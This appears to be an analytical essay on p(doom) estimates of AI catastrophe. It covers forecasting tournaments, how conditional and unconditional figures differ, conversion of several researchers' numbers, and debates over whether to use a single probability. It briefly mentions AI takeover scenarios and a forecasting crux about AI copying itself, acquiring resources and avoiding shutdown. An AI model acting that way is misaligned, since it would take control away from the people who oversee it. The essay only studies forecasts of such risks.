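People who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe. If people with that skill are also more accurate about the distant future, this favours the lower figures, but there are other explanations. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and participants who were very worried about AI overestimated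 how worried everyone else was. If the group's median is 1% and everyone predicts that the group agrees with them, a person at 1% gets a perfect score and a person at 20% gets a very poor one, even if the true risk is 20%.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others. Karger (2023) calls this "minimal convergence" in *Forecasting existential risks*. If each group had averaged its median on AI extinction with the other's, both would have reached about 1.7%. Instead, the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

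Someone can keep her forecast unchanged because she has already taken the other side's opinion into account, as Joe Carlsmith did with the superforecasters who reviewed his report. So the participants' unchanged forecasts don't show that they were giving independent impressions. A superforecaster who knew from the start that AI experts were more worried, and had decided they probably exaggerate, would learn little from hearing them say 3%. Her 0.38% would be an all-things-considered estimate that gives the experts very little weight.

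Some participants relied on other people's numbers. The background material listed earlier estimates, including Ord's 1 in 10 and several of 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated those estimates as the most extreme view a sensible person could hold. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps, and that some people had deferred to the group's average. The medians therefore mix impressions with borrowed opinions, and averaging them with Ord's or Carlsmith's figures would count some opinions twice.

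Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the debate mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, although it lasted nearly three months. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He wrote that large disagreements remained "about whether AI will have a big impact this century", and guessed that about half of that disagreement was about how powerful AI would become.

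The 0.38% could come from someone who saw a 2% chance of powerful AI this century and a 19% chance that it would kill everybody if it arrived, or from someone who put those chances at 76% and 0.5%. McCluskey's account suggests that many superforecasters were closer to the first position. But about 30 of them answered a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists by 2100, and their median was about 75%. They may have thought that even AGI wouldn't change the world very much.

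Other participants complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. The two sides might therefore have agreed if they had tried harder.

### The concerned and the sceptics

The institute tested this possibility in April and May 2023 by recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, wrote and argued, sometimes by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

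The panels estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, so disempowerment alone didn't count. A collapse meant that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's small fall may have had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They could have lowered their estimates for this reason without thinking the technology was any safer.

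Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against a simple misunderstanding as the reason they disagreed. The groups also largely agreed about how likely powerful AI is. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. McCluskey's explanation therefore doesn't work for these 22 people, although the sceptics may have read that definition as describing less dramatic AI than the concerned group did.

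Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

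The effect is small partly because the sceptics didn't expect to be surprised. According to Karger, they gave about a 1% chance that testers would find these abilities by 2030, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For those numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a finding should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%:

(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.1

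They were therefore willing to become ten times as worried, but they were almost sure that it wouldn't happen.

The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. Another pair of forecasts supports this: the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. But the thousand-year question covers a wider range of outcomes as well as a longer period, so it is hard to say how much each narrowed the gap.

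The participants also expected to be influenced by people on their own side. For both groups, a very informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in their peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in. Either way, the eleven answers on each side aren't fully independent.

### What the near-term questions can settle

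The tournament also included short-term questions on subjects like renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the answered questions. This weakens the argument that the 0.38% deserves more trust because superforecasters are better at forecasting, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either.

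Early results can also favour one side for a while, because events can disprove a forecast of too little AI progress within months, but can disprove a forecast of too much only when its deadline passes. For instance, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, when GPT-4 had probably already cost more than that. The median expert said $65 million.

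A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Karger points out that most research on forecasting concerns events with a true probability between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely ones. Checking whether 0.38% or 3% is the more accurate estimate would require the outcomes of many similar risks. Among a hundred unrelated dangers, fewer than one would happen on average if each had a 0.38% chance, compared with three if each had a 3% chance.

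The individual forecasts differ far more than the two medians do. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post, lists 163 answers on extinction from AI, converted to yearly risks. Over the whole period to 2100, the lowest nonzero answer is about one in 100 billion, and a twentieth of the nonzero answers are about one in a million or less. The people who gave these very low answers may all have meant "almost certainly not" and chosen very different numbers to express it.

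### A median year with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in which panelists answered a two-step question about AGI. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they estimated when.

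The institute defined AGI strictly. A commercially available system has to beat a professional who is better than 90% of her colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute leaves out this condition in its heading for the result, which says that experts expect AGI before 2100 "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

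If these numbers came from one forecaster, her unconditional probability for 2050 would be 40%:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same multiplication gives the other dates.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | With nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional median is the year when the last column reaches 50%, which happens when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625). This is halfway between her figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, her median is about 2057. Leaving out the condition makes AGI look about seven years closer. The mistake could be much worse with a less confident forecaster. One who gave only a 45% chance of AGI before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, even if her conditional median was still 2050.

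However, this multiplication needn't work for medians, which summarize different forecasters' answers. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 60%. Assuming it does arrive by then, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50%, 90% and 20%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey. Multiplying each panelist's two answers gives unconditional chances for 2050 of 45%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 45%. If their answers to the second question were 90%, 20% and 50% instead, the unconditional chances would be 81%, 16% and 30%, with a median of 30%. The published medians would be the same in both cases, so working out the right figure requires each panelist's answers.

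The difference could be large, because the panelists disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Their dates may also be too late. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

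The event also differs from the arrival of AGI, because AGI might exist for years before most of the panel agreed that it did, or might kill everyone before they could agree. Questions about the panel's own members have caused confusion before. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post, quotes a question about what percentage of panelists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. An answer of 25% for "rapid" is a forecast that a quarter of the panelists will choose it, and someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect that. The institute had presented the answers as if they were probabilities of each scenario, and comments under its *Introducing LEAP* thank it for correcting this.

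## Converting the estimates to one question

Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe don't specify the event or the date, but the Forecasting Research Institute specified both before asking anyone for a number. The table below lists the main figures so far, with "not stated" wherever the speaker didn't specify something.

| Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Allows for other people's views? | Counts how people will respond? |
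|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, more than 50% | Existential threat | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Hinton, 10–20% | Existential threat | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | None | Largely | Yes |
| Shah, 10% (2019) | Extinction by AI working against humans | Not stated | No extra action by longtermists | No | Everyone's except longtermists' |
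| Carlsmith, more than 10% (2022) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Partly | Yes |
| Christiano, 46% (2023) | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI is built | Extent not stated | Yes |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cotra, more likely than not | AI takeover | Not stated | Racing, scaling, naive safety effort | Not stated | No |
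| Yudkowsky and Soares, near certainty | Everyone dies | Not stated | Superintelligence built with roughly present techniques | Not stated | No |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2.6% | Extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI | Not stated | None | Not stated | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, mean 14.4% (2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% (2022) | Extinction by AI, fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | None | Varied | Not stated |

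### Four conversions

The unconditional probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 is a natural common target. Four of the figures come with enough detail to attempt the conversion. It can adjust for differences in the event, the period and the condition, but not for differences in the evidence behind each estimate. For example, Ord's 10% takes other people's opinions into account, and nobody can remove their influence without knowing how much weight he gave them.

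Ord and Carlsmith count mainly AI that pursues the wrong goals, but the target question also covers people using AI to seize power or ruin the future. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* reproduces an early breakdown that shows how much this could add. The forecaster Peter Wildeford gave 14% to disasters caused by rogue AI by 2100 and 25.2% to all existential disasters from AI, 1.8 times as much. The low conversions below assume the other disasters add nothing, and the high ones use Wildeford's ratio of 1.8.

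| Figure | Added assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Share of his risk that falls before 2100 | 80% | 100% |
| | Multiplier for other AI disasters | 1 | 1.8 |
| | Result | **8%** | **18%** |
| Carlsmith, 10% | Multiplier for the years from 2070 to 2100 | 1 | 1.38 |
| | Multiplier for other AI disasters | 1 | 1.8 |
| | Result | **10%** | **25%** |
| Christiano, 46% | Part of the 46% that is irreversible and caused by AI | 34% | 46% |
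| | Chance of powerful AI by 2090 | 74% | 95% |
| | Result | **25%** | **44%** |
| Superforecasters | Starting figure | 0.38% | 1% |
| | Multiplier to reach the target | 1.33 | 5.1 |
| | Result | **0.5%** | **5%** |

Ord's estimate covers the hundred years to 2120. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, four fifths of it falls by 2100, and if it is concentrated early, nearly all of it does.

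Carlsmith's period has to be extended instead, from 2070 to 2100. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that the systems he worries about would be feasible by 2070. If that chance rises to 90% by 2100, and the systems are just as dangerous once they exist, the risk is multiplied by 0.90 / 0.65, or 1.38. He said only that his estimate of the risk was above 10%, so if he meant 20%, both of his converted figures would double.

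Converting Christiano's figure requires the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2090, ten years before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts imply about 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100 for its definition of AGI, and a straight line between them gives 74% for 2090. The blogger Scott Alexander expects AI sooner, giving a 75% chance in *My AI Opinions* that it can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045. Someone who shares that view might well say 95% by 2090. The low conversion also assumes that only half of the 24 points Christiano gives to disasters other than takeover are both irreversible and caused by AI. Adding those 12 points to his 22 for takeover gives 34%.

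The superforecasters' estimate already has the right date and no condition, so only the event needs changing. If extinction makes up three quarters of their existential risk, as it does in Vitalik Buterin's estimate, their 0.38% for extinction becomes about 0.5% for existential catastrophe.

The high conversion starts from a different group, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, but they gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. The target counts it by definition, so their figure becomes 1% / 0.4, or 2.5%. Raising their 80% chance of feasible systems to 90% and including other AI disasters then gives:

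0.025 × (0.90 / 0.80) × 1.8 ≈ 0.05

This overrules the superforecasters on a question of ethics. They might object, but many people would disagree with them. According to *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many longtermists would call disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly.

### How much disagreement is left

Before conversion, Christiano's figure was about 120 times the superforecasters'. Afterwards it is between five and nearly 90 times theirs. Ord's and Carlsmith's ranges mostly overlap. Carlsmith's highest result equals Christiano's lowest, 25%, although their original figures were more than four times apart. So the people worried about AI could be much closer to one another than their headline figures suggest. The superforecasters still disagree with all of them, because even their highest result, 5%, is below Ord's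 lowest, 8%.

These ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the added assumptions, not each person's uncertainty about their own estimate. Ord says his estimate could be three times too high. If it is, his low result falls to 2.7%, well inside the superforecasters' range.

Amodei's 25% can't be converted. Even read literally, it sets only an upper limit, because "really, really badly" could include disasters from which humanity recovers. There is also no standard ratio for converting the probability of one kind of disaster into that of another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as outcomes that overlap but need separate arguments, and they decline to estimate the probability of any of them.

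Yudkowsky and Soares state the event clearly but don't give a probability for the condition. In the earlier example, two people who accepted their claim with 95% confidence got 28.5% and 85.5%, and either figure could match what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Cotra's claim is even harder to convert because she gave neither an exact probability of a takeover under her assumptions nor a probability that they would all hold.

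### Lists that mix the readings

Readers usually see these figures listed in one column, as if they all answered the same question. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of 39 people. Thirteen of the figures have footnotes, but five of those are only about the size of the number or how it has changed, and only three give a condition. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% assumes that somebody creates superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "more than 95%" has no footnote, so it looks like an unconditional forecast. The table correctly labels Hinton's two figures as an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate, but it doesn't make that distinction for anyone else.

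Holden Karnofsky's entry, "10–90%", is the range of estimates he found reasonable if transformative AI were to arrive soon, not his own forecast. The footnote quotes his 2022 statement that, under this assumption, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

The dates can also mislead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate of 5–50% in an interview from May 2011, but the table dates it to May 2025, when an editor looked it up.

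PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* comes from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI warns readers that people define p(doom) differently and often leave out the time horizon. The list nevertheless ranks everyone from highest to lowest, alongside Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If a pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points, his estimate of the risk without one is 80%:

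0.40 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

That would put his estimate level with Dan Hendrycks's "more than 80%", though the list doesn't show whether Hendrycks's figure also includes a chance of pausing.

Earlier versions of PauseAI's list included notes that the current one omits. In one version, PauseAI specified that Buterin's figure was the probability of an AI takeover. In another, it explained that Hinton's was the probability of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and that Christiano's 50% was the total risk by the time AI reaches human level.

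AI Impacts' list is better designed, because it has a column for what each person estimated. It draws heavily on a database by the researcher Michael Aird, who invites people to point out estimates he has misinterpreted. The list still has some errors. For example, AI Impacts describes Shah's 10% as the chance that "things with AI do not go well", but he meant the chance of extinction, which is much narrower.

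AI Impacts lists a 2019 estimate of 10% for Christiano. This is how much worse he expected the future to be because people fail to align AI, not a probability of catastrophe. It is consistent with either a 10% chance of losing everything or a certainty of losing a tenth. AI Impacts also marked it as his most recent estimate, although he had published his 46% estimate seven months before AI Impacts last edited its page.

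The same list shows how much one person's estimate can change with the condition. Shah's figure is 5% with nothing assumed and 10% without longtermists. Shah's 2021 estimate of the chance of extinction if "literally no one" tries to address problems with AI is 33–70%.

### What economists did with the lists

Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much risk from AI a society should accept in return for faster growth, and how much it should pay to remove the risk. They split p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives. The others, each assuming the earlier steps, are the chance that it takes over (p₂), the chance that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and, if they aren't, the chance that it can't correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom can come by either of the last two routes:

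p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then chose values that roughly reproduce figures from PauseAI's list. For Hinton's 50%, they used 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6:

(0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.48

Their 50% is close to Hinton's independent impression. If they had used his 10–20% instead, his estimate would have been close to the 15% they give for Elon Musk.

For Yudkowsky's "more than 95%", they set the chance of transformative AI at 95% and treated takeover and misalignment as certain. But his book makes a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, which implies nothing about p₁.

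Growiec and Prettner use the superforecasters' 0.38% in a scenario they call "Nothing Ever Changes", which gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, most of them superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If the chance of arrival is 90% rather than 20%, the 0.38% implies a risk after arrival of about 0.4% rather than 1.9%. The choice matters because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, scenarios with the same p(doom) can lead to very different growth and welfare.

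They call the values numerical illustrations that nobody should attribute to the people named, and they make no prediction of their own. Their main conclusion, that even a small risk justifies large spending on safety, doesn't depend on matching any particular person's figure. However, their summary of the literature misstates Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100. His estimate covers all existential catastrophes over a hundred years from 2020.

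### Who gets on the list

Even a perfectly labelled list would contain only the people whose numbers somebody chose to publish. Take the ten invented survey answers from earlier: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%, with a mean of 14.4%. If an answer of 20% or more is four times as likely to appear in print, the expected mix of published answers has a mean of 26.5%:

(24 + 4 × 120) / (7 + 4 × 3) ≈ 26.5

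A famous person who says 0% also makes news, so the bias needn't always go upwards.

The blogger titotal argues for a much larger bias in a June 2026 forum post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The argument applies the optimiser's curse. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the top one is probably too high, because overestimating a danger helps it reach the top. Suppose one danger has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. If someone estimates the first at 2%, eight times too high, and the second at 1.1%, the first ranks higher even though it is less likely.

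To measure the effect, titotal simulated people ranking 100 dangers. Small risks were far more common than large ones, and about a third of the estimates were too high or too low by more than a factor of 100. The median overestimate of the top danger was more than 50,000-fold, though titotal calls this figure highly uncertain.

That result depends on how small the true risks are. In the simulation, the smallest is one in ten million, and a risk ten times as large is ten times as rare, so only one danger in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more. The chance that any of the 100 dangers is that large is about 0.1%. Under the model's assumptions, a 10% risk from AI is therefore almost impossible before anybody has made an argument about AI. Also, nobody can overestimate a 1% risk by a factor of 50,000, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

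A commenter, dan.pandori, made a related complaint that the true risks in the simulation varied too little and the errors too much. The blogger reran it with more variation in the risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. A correction that size would lower Ord's converted range to about 0.1–0.2%, below the superforecasters'.

Another commenter, Jack_S, doubted that the curse applies to AI in this way. He argued that several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it against others, and that the model doesn't allow for evidence to improve an estimate. The post had anticipated part of this objection, saying that people get asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else already ranked AI highly. But that doesn't mean their answers must be wrong. Someone who checks the arguments herself can find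 the original mistake, if there is one, though she may also repeat it.

The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate based almost entirely on intuition, especially if the danger was picked from a long list. How much to lower it depends on how common large risks are, which the simulation can't show because titotal had to assume an answer to build it.

### Which reading for which decision

Someone choosing between actions needs the probability of catastrophe given each one. The researcher Adam Gleave gave something close to this in a 2019 interview listed by AI Impacts. He put the chance of significant harm from AI at 60–70% without safety efforts, 30–40% with middling efforts and 10–20% with the best. A funder can see from those numbers what better safety work might achieve. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise recommends giving several probabilities, each for a different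 response society could choose.

A headline figure and one alternative aren't enough. In 2023 the researcher Andrew Critch gave an 80% chance that humanity wouldn't survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. Taking the second figure as 90%, suppose he thought such an effort had an even chance of happening. The risk with regulation would then be 70%:

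(0.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.70) = 0.80

If he gave it only a one in four chance, the risk with regulation would be 50%. Regulation would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in one case and 40 in the other, and both cases are consistent with his two published figures.

A government deciding whether to allow transformative AI should also leave out the chance that it never arrives, since whether it arrives is what the government is deciding. In the scenario that Growiec and Prettner match to Yoshua Bengio's 20%, all four probabilities are one half, and p(doom) is about 19%. If transformative AI arrives, the risk is 37.5%.

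A person planning around a danger she can't affect needs an unconditional probability, and it should be her all-things-considered estimate. Suppose she is saving for retirement, and each dollar she saves will grow to three by the time she needs it. If she sees a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe makes her savings worthless before then, a dollar saved is worth $2.70 on average. If she instead uses someone's 80% estimate that assumes the world stays on its present course, she will value that dollar at only 60 cents and may stop saving. She also needs to match the estimate's period to her retirement date and check which outcomes it counts, since a pension might still pay out under some kinds of disempowerment.

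An average of several experts' estimates should use their independent impressions, so it should include Hinton's "more than 50%" rather than the 10–20% he gives after taking other people's views into account. A reader can then use the average as evidence for their own all-things-considered estimate, but can treat it as an answer to their question only if the experts were all estimating the same event.

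Which danger to work on depends less on the size of the risk than on how much the work would reduce it, as a commenter called simon pointed out under titotal's post. If a year's funding could cut either a 10% risk to 9.9% or a 1% risk to 0.5%, the second use would remove five times as much risk.

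## Whether to keep the single number

Someone saving for retirement needs a different figure from someone funding safety research, so it is fair to ask whether people should exchange a single number at all. Isaac King argued in 2024 that they should stop, and Yudkowsky has also complained about the habit. In 2026 the LessWrong writer who wants to be counted as 100% in averages called p(doom) a dumb meme. A better question fixes the complaints about what the number refers to, but other complaints would apply however clearly the question was worded.

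### Vague or falsely precise

The LessWrong writer adds another meaning to King's list, used by people who accept that AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at about zero because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand humans alive for science.

Commenters replied that "I'm worried about AI risk" is just as vague, and that a number at least shows how worried someone is. He answered that he doesn't mind vagueness when people notice it, as they do when they hear "I'm worried" and know to ask what about. A listener who hears "40%" may think she has already understood. The headlines about Christiano support his point, but they don't show that people should stop giving numbers. Another LessWrong commenter gave an event, a date and a condition in two sentences, putting the chance that no human will be alive in 100 years at 93%, or 2% if all AI research stopped.

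The LessWrong writer would rather exchange evidence than conclusions, partly because averaging conclusions can count opinions twice. He imagines a man called Gloomer, whose gloomy temperament alone gives him odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct. Gloomer learns of a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. A listener who starts at 50% and averages her figure with his will go up to 70%, although the only thing he has learned is reassuring. If she asks what changed his mind, she finds evidence that divided his odds by 11. Applied to her own even odds, it takes her down to about 8%:

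1 / (1 + 11) ≈ 0.083

This works only if the technique was new to her and she trusts his judgement of its importance. The 11 is also a guess, probably a harder one to make than the 90%.

### The number as a badge

Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people to stop trading AGI arrival dates at parties, and then they began trading p(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he compares the number to an astrological sign, which people use to say who they are. King likewise thinks it has become a way for people who worry about AI to recognize each other, and an easy target for everyone else.

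A better definition wouldn't help much, since people can use a precise number as a badge too. Dropping the number might not help either. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that believing AI might kill everyone is a much stronger badge than any term for it. King replied that people react to phrases more than to ideas. He noted that campaigners had persuaded the world to worry about climate change and nuclear war without leading with probabilities, and he recommended plain phrases such as "it's risky" for a general audience. But the commenter expected people to answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. That answer is hard to rebut without saying how risky AI is.

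Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter liked this because he had once argued fruitlessly with someone about free speech until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and they quickly agreed. Others found the question unclear because it doesn't specify whose policy it means or how much risk may remain. One person might describe a policy that leaves a 10% risk and another one that leaves 0.1%. Someone compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years.

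The answers can still be informative. One commenter wanted the United States and China to enforce a permanent global halt if AGI needs far more computing power than today's models, but thought perhaps no policy would be enough if somebody could build AGI for under $50 million. A listener learns much more about his reasoning from this than from "90%".

### What a rough number can sort

The host of Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, agrees that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. He still asks guests for a number because more than a third of them object to the question or give what he considers a crazy value, like 0.1%. He says the answer may give only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the 10–90% range, learning whether a guest is in that range gives 0.92 bits.

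He cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose figure was above 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1%. He thinks their disagreement about policy follows from those numbers. That may be true, but people also adjust their estimates to suit policies they already like, and we can't tell from the two numbers whether the estimates or the policy views came first.

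This rough sorting can work even when the question is ambiguous. Christiano could be quoted at 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and all four fall between 10% and 90%. But the imaginary forecaster's answers ran from 1% to 50%, so she could fall inside or outside that range depending on how she understood the question.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using the number to decide what to talk about. If an employee of a leading AI company says less than 1%, the author explains the arguments. If the employee says 80%, the conversation can go straight to what someone in that job should do. The author assumes that people who give very low numbers are probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". That assumption is too hasty, since the superforecasters' median was 0.38% after months of debate.

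The stronger part of this defence is that hearing a number naturally leads people to ask for the reasons behind it. The author's figure is about 80%, and most of the other 20% is the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. If that chance is 15%, the author's figure implies a 94% risk without such a policy (0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94).

Asking for a number can also get people to say what they really think. One LessWrong commenter has noticed that many safety researchers are cheerful in conversation and describe the risk only as "high", as a climate scientist might describe the risk from climate change, even though some of them think everyone will probably die.

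### Whether a forecast gives up control

The LessWrong writer also objects that p(doom) treats the future as something to watch rather than choose. People don't need to forecast whether they will say "Zimbabwe" in the next minute, because they can decide. He imagines telling his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She might take this as a lack of commitment and answer 14%, and each new forecast would make divorce more likely. Similarly, a company leader who predicts that rivals won't slow down suggests to them that her company won't either.

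Few people run an AI company, though. One commenter thought the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices, so he can forecast the outcome much as a spectator would.

Others answered that people's choices are linked. Suppose that 100,000 campaigners, contributing equally, could cut the risk from 50% to 30%. One campaigner then removes 0.0002 percentage points. But if a tenth of them think so much like her that they will all campaign or all stay at home, her choice is linked to a 2-point change in the risk. A sceptic replied that such links are probably rare and weaken quickly as people's reasoning differs. Even if the link is real, she causes only the 0.0002 points herself. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should count the rest of the 2 points, and no definition of p(doom) will settle that.

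People who do have power need to know the risk under each of their options, as a funder does. Everyone else can forecast failure and still try to prevent it. A commenter gave the example of a high school football captain facing a team of top professionals, who should try hard to win but would be foolish to expect it. The commenter admitted that most people confuse trying to win with expecting to win, which is a reason to be careful when stating a high number in public.

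### Spinning the wheel

Another LessWrong writer proposed in 2026 keeping the single number but defining it by a choice. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that dooms the world with probability *p* and otherwise saves it. You can accept the spin or let history take its course. If *p* is 0 you should accept, and if *p* is 100% you should refuse. Your p(doom) is the value of *p* at which you switch.

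A forecasting contest can reward someone who always says 0%, because he is never scored when he is wrong. The wheel avoids this problem because the prize is the outcome itself, so nobody has to be around to collect, as with the red ball in the urn.

It also settles what kind of estimate the person is giving. If she doesn't spin, history goes as it really will, including how people respond to the danger, so her figure is unconditional. And because the world is at stake, she has every reason to use all her evidence, including other people's opinions, so it is an all-things-considered estimate.

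The wheel doesn't show which outcomes count as doom. A reader commented that Elon Musk considers permanent disempowerment without extinction a good outcome. If so, he and Christiano would count different outcomes as doom.

There is also a problem if "win" is better than ordinary survival. Suppose the forecaster sees a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. She values a win at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and thinks that a future without a catastrophe would be worth 0.8 on average. Letting history take its course is then worth 0.7:

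0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7

Spinning is worth 1 − *p*, so she should accept any wheel with less than a 30% chance of losing. The wheel gives her a p(doom) of 30%, although she thinks catastrophe is only 12.5% likely. To fix this, the genie could promise that "win" leads to whatever would have happened without a catastrophe this century, and "lose" to whatever would have happened with one. She would then switch at exactly 12.5%. (Some people might refuse to spin at any odds, because they think it is worse to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one.)

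### Whether any number has a basis

Asking better questions can address vagueness, double counting and most of the charge of fatalism, but it can't show that the answers have any basis. Even with the Forecasting Research Institute's careful definitions, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in 100 billion to at least 22%.

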